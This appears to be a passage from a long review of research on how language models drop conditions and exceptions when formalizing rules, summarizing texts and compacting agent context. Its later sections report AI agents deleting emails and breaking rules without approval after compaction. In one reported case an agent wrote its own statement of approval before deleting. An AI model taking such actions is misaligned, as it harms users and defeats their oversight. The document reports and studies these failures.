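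Ayon and colleagues attribute many of these losses to "evidence granularity", meaning that a piece of text was the wrong size for the next step. A passage might bundle several claims, or a statement might be too narrow to fill a template without invented details. Of the problems behind the judge's revisions to statements, 30.4% were bundled claims and 20.4% were wording that depended on context. One statement in the paper's illustration, "It must run with all the operating systems that Qt supports", depends on context because it no longer identifies what "it" is.

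Some losses were deliberate, because the judge could remove statements it classified as redundant, vague or not useful. That may be reasonable when preparing material for software design, but vague rules in a company policy still apply. The judge rarely recommended additions, even though coverage was often low, so it either classified the missing content as unimportant or failed to detect that it was missing.

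The judge was also lenient. It accepted 33% of the statements and 29% of the filled templates that human raters had rejected. It passed nearly all the filled templates after revision, while a stricter model passed between 54.8% and 97.1%.

The rebuilt documents varied widely in how well they supported the original statements. The median AlignScore was between 0.76 and 0.84, but in one document a quarter of the statements scored 0.04 or less. Ayon and colleagues ran each model only once, so the model rankings could change on another run.

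### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes how a system may behave over time. Its operators include G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). For example, Rule 2 could become:

G(returned → F refunded)

This means that whenever an EU customer has returned an order in time, a refund eventually follows. The arrow stands for "if … then". Software can check a formula like this against a model of the refund system.

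The formula leaves out the 14 days because LTL can order events but has no clock, so the writer has to put the deadline in the definition of "returned". LTL also has no operator for "may" or "should", because a formula only separates acceptable sequences of events from unacceptable ones. To express a permission, the writer has to invent a fact such as "refund allowed" and decide when it is true.

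Permissions were hard for models too. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) selected 15 requirements from seven documents and had six models translate each one five times. They judged the 450 formulas by hand and accepted any that was logically equivalent to a correct translation. About three quarters were correct, with rates from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2.

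The difficulty depended less on length than on the kind of rule. All 30 attempts succeeded on a requirement to keep retrying a failed setup until one of several things happened. Only 5 of 30 succeeded on a shorter requirement that allowed manual override except during two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. GPT-5 mini translated it as:

G((a & !e & !h) → X p)

Here *a* means that automatic control is selected, *e* and *h* are the two excluded conditions, *p* means that manual override is permitted, and "!" means "not". The formula permits override when neither condition holds, which seems right. But during EMCON, the part before the arrow is false, and an "if … then" statement is logically true whenever its "if" part is false, so the formula is satisfied even if the system permits override during EMCON.

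"Allowed except during" combines a permission with a prohibition, and the model wrote only the permission. Adding G((e | h) → !p), which means that override is never permitted during either condition, would supply the prohibition. The first formula might have been enough in a policy that forbids everything it doesn't mention, but LTL has no such default. Rule 1 would raise the same problem.

Under another requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Models often translated one role and omitted the other, and only 8 of 30 attempts succeeded.

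The most common error in the incorrect formulas was missing content, with 32 cases. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement. Only two cases involved incorrect syntax, so a syntax checker would have accepted nearly all the incorrect formulas. Fifteen requirements are too few to estimate how often models fail on permissions in general, but the errors are specific enough to look for.

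*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested the translation of 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems into formulas. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o found 98.5% of the basic facts that the formulas needed but combined them correctly in only 49 formulas. In one case, it omitted "eventually", so its formula required an output immediately, while the experts' translation allowed a delay.

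Req2LTL uses a language model to arrange the requirement as a tree, with the overall scope at the top and single facts at the bottom. Ordinary software then checks the tree's structure and turns it into a formula by fixed rules. With GPT-4o, all 112 formulas were grammatically valid and 99 (88.4%) were correct, but 13 had errors of meaning. When the researchers removed the tree, accuracy fell to 65.2%.

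Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to ambiguous or incomplete requirements. In one requirement, a control system should start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. Req2LTL translated this as "eventually", which would allow any delay, while the experts wanted "at the next step". Engineers corrected all 13 formulas within ten minutes by editing diagrams of the trees.

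The experts' translations also involve choices. One requirement says to average the readings of two navigation modules *unless* the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula uses "until", which in LTL also requires the second event to happen eventually. A system that kept averaging forever because neither event occurred would therefore violate the formula, although the English allows it. If accuracy were scored against the reference translations, this stricter formula would count as correct.

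The benchmark also leaves out requirements that LTL can't express, including those with exact time limits, so the 88.4% applies only to rules that already fit LTL.

### Revisions judged by the author

The people who wrote a requirement can judge whether a revision preserves their meaning. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 software engineering students and professionals to write five requirements each for a new programming tool, using the user story template: "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]." Unlike EARS, this template has a slot for the reason but none for conditions. GPT-4o then revised each requirement using information about its writer's background.

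The 26 requirement authors generally preferred the revisions, including for how well they represented the original intent. They identified factual or logical errors in only 7 of the 130 revisions, and 20 of them reported no lost information in any of their five. But comments about weaknesses included nine mentions of lost meaning, lost focus or a change of theme. One person objected that the model had replaced words they wanted to keep, and another said a revision missed the core of the requirement.

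These figures count only the problems that people noticed. The ten more experienced participants found six of the seven errors, or one in about 8 of the revisions they received, while the others found one in 80. The less experienced participants may have received better revisions, but they may also have missed errors.

In 43% of cases, participants said the revision added something important that they had not written. Such an addition can improve a requirement when the author is there to confirm it. If a model made the same addition while converting an old policy that nobody was available to explain, it would be an invention.

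### Deciding what to do with the gaps

A stricter form makes some gaps easier to see. An EARS sentence without a system name is visibly incomplete, and Req2LTL's software can reject a tree in which "until" has only one part. But filling the gap requires a decision that the source may not support. For example, a model that must translate "as soon as possible" into either "eventually" or "at the next step" changes the requirement's meaning either way.

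Designers respond differently to the pressure to fill in missing details. Roßkothen and colleagues' system withholds automatic reviewer feedback that calls for a specific value missing from the source, so that the feedback doesn't prompt the converting model to make up a number. Darif and colleagues instead tell the model to look for missing template elements in a description of the avionics domain. That can supply a correct technical term, but a general description of online stores could not show whether a particular store's managers meant 30 days from purchase or from delivery. Ayon and colleagues recommend treating an empty field as a sign that the source needs clarification or more context.

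People can choose between several plausible formulas without reading logic. In *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026), users accept or reject example sequences of events, and each answer eliminates some candidate formulas. On five sets of safety-critical requirements, this method was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier methods and reduced manual checking by a factor of up to 10.83.

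Some rules should stay in prose. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a system that extracts single requirements, sets aside those that software cannot verify, and translates only the rest into formulas. This avoids forcing a rule such as "Agents must be polite" into a formula. But the rules it sets aside still bind the agents, so the store has to keep them alongside the formulas.

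## Summarizing documents with conditions and exceptions

An empty slot in a template shows that something is missing, but nothing in a prose summary marks an omission. If a model shortens the store's handbook to one page, readers expect the summary to leave things out, so they have little reason to suspect that the final-sale exception is missing.

Most studies of what summaries lose use scientific articles, clinical notes, news and court opinions. They usually score facts, arguments or hedges rather than conditions on duties and permissions, so their percentages don't measure how often summaries lose rules. Models might keep a policy's conditions more often than the limits of a medical trial, because words like "unless" stand out, or less often, because policies pack more conditions into each sentence. The studies are more useful for showing which kinds of content models tend to drop and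 which instructions help models keep it.

### Conclusions broader than the source

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. 4,300 of the summaries were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles. The researchers called a text's conclusions *restricted* if they stayed within what the study had observed, and *generalized* if at least one went further in any of three ways. The examples below adapt theirs.

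| Change | Restricted | Generalized |
|---|---|---|
| A limited group becomes a whole category | Most children in the study liked sweets | Children like sweets |
| Past tense becomes present | Coffee did not cause more extra heartbeats | Coffee does not cause more extra heartbeats |
| A description becomes advice | Patients benefit from the therapy | Doctors should recommend the therapy |

In one diabetes trial, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the duration.

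Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. The models differed widely, as the next table shows for the six newer ones. They summarized 100 medical abstracts, but 20 of these already had generalized conclusions, so only summaries of the other 80 could count as newly broadened. The table's columns show results for three prompts: a simple request for a summary, one that told the model to work step by step, and one that told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

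| Model | Broadened, simple prompt (of 80) | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but there were exceptions. With the simple prompt, the older GPT-4 Turbo generalized the conclusions in 50 of its 100 summaries of these abstracts, compared with 46 for DeepSeek and 41 for ChatGPT-4.5.

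Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The researchers suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The instruction also didn't mention scope, so a model could treat "the drug is effective" as an accurate short form of the trial's result. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

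The researchers compared models with people on 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to generalize. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the experts' odds of doing so. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 25% of the experts' summaries had generalized, for example, 62% of the models' would have. Press officers and marketers might also generalize more than these experts, who were writing for other doctors.

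Losing a trial's dose and duration is a lot like losing the conditions of a rule. The other changes in the first table apply less well to policies, because most rules are already in the present tense and policies already consist of instructions. But a model that turned "agents refunded most late orders last year" into "agents should refund late orders" would be inventing a rule.

No published study appears to have repeated this test on 2026 models. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, examined how people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, interpreted unqualified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged such statements more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. The paper suggests that this could explain why models use such statements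 so often in summaries, but it did not test summaries.

### Hedges in clinical notes

Du, Lu and Qu's *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested a related problem on somewhat newer models. The researchers extracted 9,184 pairs from 1,200 clinical documents. Each pair was a medical finding and the words expressing its certainty, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) summarized the documents for clinicians and rewrote them in plain language for patients. The researchers then checked whether each finding was still there and, if so, whether its certainty was the same.

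With a basic prompt, the summaries for clinicians kept 50% to 55% of the findings and preserved the original level of certainty for 43% to 46% of those. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives about 23% to 24% of all findings kept with their original certainty. Roughly two in five of the kept findings had become definite statements. The summaries for patients kept fewer findings and distorted more of them, and a plain-language version of a policy may carry the same risk.

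A second prompt told the models to rely only on the source, add no diagnoses and preserve hedged statements instead of making them definite. In the clinicians' summaries, the share of findings that remained intact rose to between 33% and 42%.

This instruction helped, while the accuracy prompt in Peters and Chin-Yee's study did harm. One likely reason is that this instruction named the content to protect, although the models, texts and measures also differed. If that is the reason, "keep every deadline, spending limit and exception" would suit the store's policy better than "be accurate", but neither study tested such an instruction on rules.

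Du and colleagues' results cover more than hedges, because 35% of their pairs were plain negatives such as "no pneumonia". Software extracted the pairs, and human reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. When the researchers asked Gemini directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level 78% of the time. Models can therefore lose a hedge in a summary even if they can recognize it when asked.

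### Content in the middle of a long document

A rule's position in a document may also affect how well a model summarizes it. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) had models summarize groups of articles and scientific papers divided into sections. A checking program matched each summary sentence to the article or section that best supported it, then scored how well the source supported the sentence.

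On four of the six datasets, the average faithfulness scores formed a U shape. Summary statements about the beginning and end of the input were more faithful than those about the middle. The scores don't measure coverage, so they would not fall if a summary skipped the middle entirely.

The pattern has exceptions. On the dataset with the longest inputs, Gemini 1.5 Pro did better in the middle. Wan and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarize the same articles in different orders. On the longest-input dataset, faithfulness was 63% with the most important articles first, 67% with them in the middle and 85% with them last. Putting the most important texts in the middle gave the worst results on a dataset of short scientific texts, but slightly the best on one of medical papers. Moving the final-sale exception to the top of the handbook might therefore help with one model and length but not with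 another.

The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the checking program was unreliable. Its balanced accuracy against human judgments was about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

An obvious remedy is to give the model less text at a time. The researchers tried two ways of doing this with GPT-4o:

- **Hierarchical merging:** The model summarizes each document separately, then combines the summaries.
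- **Incremental updating:** The model summarizes the first document, then revises its summary after reading each of the others.

Both methods were less faithful than a single request to summarize everything. With incremental updating, the model tended either to keep its existing summary or to focus on the newest document, so content from the middle was still covered poorly. An AI agent that replaces its earlier context with a summary may have a similar problem.

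Wan and colleagues offer no separate explanation for hierarchical merging, but it has a clear weakness, which is that the model that combines the summaries doesn't see the original documents. If the summary of the refund chapter includes only "agents may refund small orders", that model cannot recover the $100 limit and might insert a guess instead.

Telling GPT-4o to focus on the beginning or end of a document made the summary more faithful to that part, but telling it to focus on the middle worked less reliably. On two datasets, the summaries were most faithful to the middle when the prompt told the model to focus on another part.

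### Which parts of an argument survive

*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2026) measured whether summaries preserve each part of an argument. It used 1,049 court opinions, in which annotators had marked the legal issues, reasons and conclusions, and 40 computer graphics articles with similar labels. Issues, reasons and conclusions made up only about 8% of the text of the opinions but two thirds of the human-written summaries. A long policy can be hard to summarize for the same reason if a few sentences of rules are scattered among pages of background.

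The Argument Representation Coverage method breaks each marked argument into small facts. An LLM judge decides whether the summary states each fact correctly, misstates it or omits it. An argument's score is the share of its facts that the summary states correctly, and the summary's score is the average of the argument scores.

The summary of one opinion, about a search warrant, included one of three facts about the issue. It left out that the police were looking for weapons and that the case involved an attempted robbery. It included one of three facts about the reason and all of the conclusion, so its score was (1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 3, or about 0.56. A reader would learn that the court upheld the warrant but would know little about what the police wanted to find or what test the judge applied.

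The table gives results for 100 of the opinions and for the scientific articles, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Summarizer | Coverage, opinions | Facts missing, opinions | Facts wrong, opinions | Coverage, articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.68 | 35.7% | 2.0% | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.68 | 35.5% | 2.0% | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 40.1% | 2.1% | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.45 | 56.3% | 4.6% | 0.67 |
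| Human writers | 0.99 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.84 |

The models omitted facts far more often than they misstated them. The human summaries scored nearly perfectly on the opinions, but the arguments that the judge looked for appear to have come from those same summaries, which would inflate the score. On the articles, where the comparison is fairer, the best model came close to the human writers.

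The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of each opinion, while the human summaries showed no such pattern. They also covered conclusions better than issues or reasons. To compare the categories, Elaraby and Litman calculated a bias score:

bias = (1 − coverage) / log(1 + share of the document's arguments in that category)

A higher score means worse representation. Dividing by the logarithm gives extra weight to rare categories. With the same coverage, a category that made up 10% of the arguments would score about five times as high as one that made up 60%, so the score is not a rate of loss. Conclusions generally kept their advantage when the researchers compared arguments of similar length or position.

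If the same preference applied to rules, a summary would tend to keep "agents may refund the order" and omit the circumstances in which they may do so. This is a guess, because a court's reason for a decision differs from a condition in a rule. The models were also small, and the prompt asked only for a summary of a certain length, without explaining what mattered.

### European laws and policy reports

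More capable models still summarize less well than human writers. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two Chinese models on five datasets, one of which contained EU legal texts in 24 languages. Human judges compared each model's summary with one written by a person, without knowing which was which, and ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset.

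On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored an average of 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so the models conveyed less despite having more room. But an informativeness score covers a whole summary, so a judge could give a high score to a summary of a law that omitted an important exception.

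Other evidence is more favorable to models. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* found that models and human annotators made comparable errors, and that models more often assessed the quality of the research. The comparison was exploratory and too small for statistical tests.

Summaries of regulations are sometimes less than one two-hundredth of the length of the original. A 40,000-word regulation would then be cut to under 200 words, too few to include every exception. The summary can still tell readers that exceptions exist and where to find them. A one-page handbook could do this in six words: "Other limits apply; see section 4." Similarly, *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) argues that tools that summarize scientific literature should report how much they removed and how easily readers could recover it.

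Models also have trouble judging whether a report supports a claim. In a benchmark from the research organization RAND, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), models had to sort claims about RAND's reports into six categories of truthfulness. The categories distinguish, for example, unsupported assertions from partial inaccuracies and inferences. Overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%.

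Calling a partly inaccurate claim unsupported would count as an error, even though either label would warn a reader. The models therefore did not necessarily accept half of the false claims. The benchmark tests how well models judge claims, not how well they write summaries, so it is more relevant to using a model as a reviewer. In a review, the difference between a rule stated in the policy and one that someone might infer from it can determine whether the rule is an invention.

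### What a test of rule loss would need

A direct test would summarize policies with a known list of conditions and exceptions, then count how many remain in the summary. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which is about detecting unsupported content in model output, shows how to write suitable texts. Its instructions for generating test documents call for at least four or five important claims with heavy qualifications, such as "subject to regulatory approval". Dropping that condition would change when a company may act as well as how certain the claim sounds.

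Other documents put similar claims next to each other so that they are easy to conflate. For example, one sentence is about a bank expanding its equities desk in London, and the next is about it opening a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt. A careless summarizer would write that the bank expanded both businesses in both cities. Rules 1 and 2 would also work well as such a pair.

The test should also report how many rules the summary keeps in full, because an average can hide how many rules have changed. Rule 1 has two conditions, an exception and the words "without approval". If a model kept each of these four parts 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would keep all four only 66% of the time. A summary could then score 90% for coverage while changing about a third of such rules.

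### A developer's shortened safety policies

AI developers also shorten their own rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to reason about its safety policies before answering. To make training examples, OpenAI sorted requests into safety categories and gave a model a specification tailored to each request's category. The model used the specification to write its reasoning and an answer. OpenAI then removed the specification from the examples so that a model trained on them would learn to recall the policy without being shown it.

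Including every policy each time would have had drawbacks. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that long policy texts slow a model down and that it may miss the instruction it needs. A shorter text can therefore improve compliance even though it contains fewer rules.

The sorting step could leave out a rule that matters. In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website, so that the police can't find them. A specification that covered only sexual content might lack guidance on how to respond to someone evading the police. OpenAI partly guarded against this by having a second model with access to the safety policies score the examples and filter out poor ones.

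*STAR-1* (2025) used a similar method, drawing on public usage policies from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to write eight new policies, one for each category of harm. It paired a request that belonged to several categories with each category's policy separately. A request that involved both privacy and fraud could therefore produce two training examples, neither of which showed the model how to apply the two policies together.

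OpenAI reports that o1, one of the resulting models, outperformed GPT-4o at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so training with tailored specifications can work well. Measuring how much the tailoring lost would require training a second model on the full policies and comparing the two.

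## Shortening an agent's instructions while it works

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to wait for her approval. It had worked well in a test inbox for weeks, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that she had asked the agent for suggestions and added "don't action until I tell you to". She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the replacement of an agent's earlier context with a summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept deleting emails. The lost instruction does not explain why those messages had no effect, so it may be only part of the cause.

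After compaction, an agent usually has only the summary, whereas someone who doubts a one-page version of the store's handbook can open the full handbook. The agent can recover a rule missing from the summary only if the user repeats it or a file contains it.

### How compaction works

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user's messages, the agent's reasoning and the output of every tool all take up space, so a long session eventually fills the window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe what the software that runs the agent usually does next:

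1. It compares the length of the session with a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the window.
2. When the session reaches the threshold, it asks a model, usually the agent's own, to summarize the work so far.
3. It starts a fresh context containing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent works from this new context until the window fills again.

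The request in step 2 is about finishing the task. In Anthropic's standard prompt, for example, it covers anything that would help the agent continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned. "Don't delete anything yet" doesn't fit any of these. A user may also state a rule only once, at the start, while the task comes up on every turn. When an agent obeys a prohibition, it often has nothing to report, because the forbidden thing didn't happen.

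Summaries also stay short however long the session was. In tests by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used about 670 tokens on average to summarize 10,000 tokens of tool use and about 860, only 28% more, to summarize 100,000.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with a simulated inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. They asked gpt-oss-120b to go through it and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The software compacted the session when it passed 100,000 tokens, using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw, called Pi, which has a heading for constraints and preferences. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which approved a deletion.

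In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction.

The 100 sessions came from only 20 runs. Each run produced one summary, and the researchers continued from that summary five times with different phrases. The result before compaction is therefore based on 20 separate runs, and the instruction survived in 5 of the 20 summaries.

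The agent violated the instruction by deleting emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the instruction was missing, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where it remained. In one session that the researchers describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The tool had no approval check. Requiring the user to click a button first would have blocked all of these deletions, regardless of what the summary contained.

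### How often constraints survive

Wang and colleagues then built ConPACT, a larger set of tests, to measure how often compaction loses what they call side constraints. These are user instructions that govern how the agent does its task and keep applying during the session. The researchers wrote 15, three for each of five types.

| Type | What it governs | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails, but let me send them |
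| Information | What it may reveal or pass to tools | Never include my name |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several acceptable options it picks | Use metric measurements |
| Output | The form of the response | Reply only in bullet points |

Some of these losses are safer than others. One action constraint tells the agent *not* to ask for confirmation before running commands. An agent that loses this constraint will ask unwanted questions, while one that loses the rule about drafts may send an email the user never saw.

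The researchers inserted each constraint into 150 long histories: 50 chatbot conversations, 50 sessions with tools and 50 research projects. Most tests used histories of about 100,000 tokens. Few real conversations are that long, so the researchers joined about 128 shorter ones on similar topics to make each chat history, and about seven shorter sessions to make each tool-use history. They usually put the constraint in the user's first message. In other tests, they put it in the middle of the history or in the last message, or repeated it in several places.

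GPT-5.4 judged retention, and a human annotator agreed with its judgments on all 50 sampled summaries. In the compliance test, gpt-oss-120b received the summary and a new request. For example, when asked to email Sarah that the user would be late, the model could either show a draft or send the email.

A model that has never seen the constraint will still choose the right response about half the time, so a compliance rate of 55% means little by itself. The researchers therefore calculated **effective retention**:

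effective retention = (A − B) / (C − B)

- A is compliance after compaction.
- B is compliance with a full history that never contained the constraint.
- C is compliance when the constraint appears again right after the summary.

An effective retention score of 1 means that the agent complied as well as if someone had just restated the constraint, and 0 means that it did no better than if the user had never mentioned it. For tool-use histories that gpt-oss-120b summarized with the Pi prompt, compliance was 60.7% after summarization, compared with 46.1% when the constraint was never mentioned and 98.4% when it had just been restated. Effective retention was therefore about 0.28.

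The next table shows retention for constraints in the first message. GPT-5.4-mini has a larger context window, so its histories were about 220,000 tokens long.

| Summarizer and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
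| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Average retention was 17%, or about 23% without the two methods that don't write summaries. Those two kept almost nothing. One keeps only the last five turns, so it was bound to lose a constraint from the first message. The other deletes individual words.

GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt kept nearly every constraint in the research histories, which contain one or two user messages, but very few in the chats, which contain hundreds. The joined chats are also less coherent than a real session, which may exaggerate the loss.

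Compaction caused only part of the low compliance. Even with the full tool-use history, including the constraint, gpt-oss-120b complied only 65.1% of the time. The same formula gives about 0.36 for that figure, not much higher than the 0.28 after compaction. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the distance between the constraint and the request.

The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, which are reports and requests about software. Coding agents had worked on these issues in sessions of 90,000 to 110,000 tokens. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Compliance after compaction was still 80% to 86%, compared with 93% to 98% when the constraint was repeated after the summary. The researchers could not calculate effective retention because the constraints had shaped the whole session, so they had no history without the constraints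 for comparison.

### What makes a constraint more likely to survive

Shorter sessions helped most. On the tool-use histories, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew. Compacting earlier could therefore preserve more constraints each time, but the agent would have to compact more often. Wang and colleagues did not test which effect would be larger over a complete session.

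Later constraints also survived more often. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, retention on tool-use histories was 36% for constraints in the first message, 57% for those in the middle and 80% for those in the last. Wan and colleagues found a U shape instead for the faithfulness of long summaries, with the beginning also doing well. Wang and colleagues argue that later constraints benefit from being closer to the request to summarize, which comes at the end. Consistent with this explanation, when they halved the length of the histories, retention rose by 23 points for constraints at the start and only 1 point for those at the end.

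Wording made a smaller difference. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of constraints stated plainly and 22% of those introduced with "This is an important constraint". Also adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 24%. Repeating a constraint helped, but the benefit leveled off after about ten repetitions.

Process constraints generally survived least often. Preferences survived somewhat more often, but no type averaged more than 36% across the three kinds of history.

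### Results on larger models

Salle and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on long programming and research tasks. In one set of tasks, ProgramBench, the agent has to rebuild a program that it can run without seeing the source code. The first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original, use the internet, or build the new program on top of the old one.

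On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, though the models differed widely. These losses are smaller than most of those in ConPACT, but the rules here were also part of the assignment, in a single continuous session. The test covered only two programs, so the exact rate could differ for other tasks.

The researchers also examined real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as it dropped instructions about what to build. In the store example, compaction would be more likely to keep "process today's returns" than "don't email customers about them".

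Ordinary performance scores may not reveal this problem. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, changing the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens made little difference to task scores. The goal of these tasks doesn't change, and the agent can reread its files to see what it has done. But those files don't contain rules given only in the conversation, so the agent could lose an instruction to stay off the internet and still write a program that passes its tests.

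### From missing rules to broken rules

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents break the rules that compaction removes. In each test, an agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It then worked through unrelated tasks before being asked to do something that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's action directly, for example by looking at the recipient's address.

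The main experiment had 1,323 episodes, covering seven models, nine rules and several conditions. Each condition had 189 episodes, 27 per model. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of episodes.

| Model | Violations with no rule given | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
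| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |

DeepSeek and Kimi broke rules more often after compaction than when they had never received the rules. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden task look like normal pending work. But each figure comes from only 27 episodes, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

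An LLM judge checked whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents violated the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing. These totals also include episodes in which someone had tampered with the material. When three judges separately checked 81 compaction episodes, the rates were 0% and 40%.

In a more direct test, GLM-5.1 did not break the rule when it was visible in a history of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary and changed nothing else, the rate returned to zero, so the missing rule caused these violations rather than the length of the text.

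#### Company rules and common safety norms

The effect depended strongly on the kind of rule. Five of the nine rules were company policies that a model could not guess, including a $100 spending limit, a ban on emails in other languages and a requirement to use a certain server region. Compaction raised violations of these policies by 50 percentage points on average. The other four were common safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number, and their violations rose by only 6 points.

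Chen attributes the difference to training, because models often refuse clearly dangerous requests even without a rule. The refund limits in Rule 1 are company policies in this sense. A model could not learn from its general training that this store sets the limit at $100 rather than $200. A test that used only widely shared safety norms could therefore make compaction look much safer than it is for a store.

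#### Short summaries and different summarizers

When Chen cut the summary's maximum length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules it kept fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main experiment also used a tight limit, so its 30% violation rate may overstate the rate for agents allowed longer summaries. But the summaries in ConPACT ran to hundreds of tokens and still lost most constraints, because they covered far longer histories.

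For the five company policies, Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue the task. Each figure in the table is the violation rate across 15 episodes.

| Who wrote the summary | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

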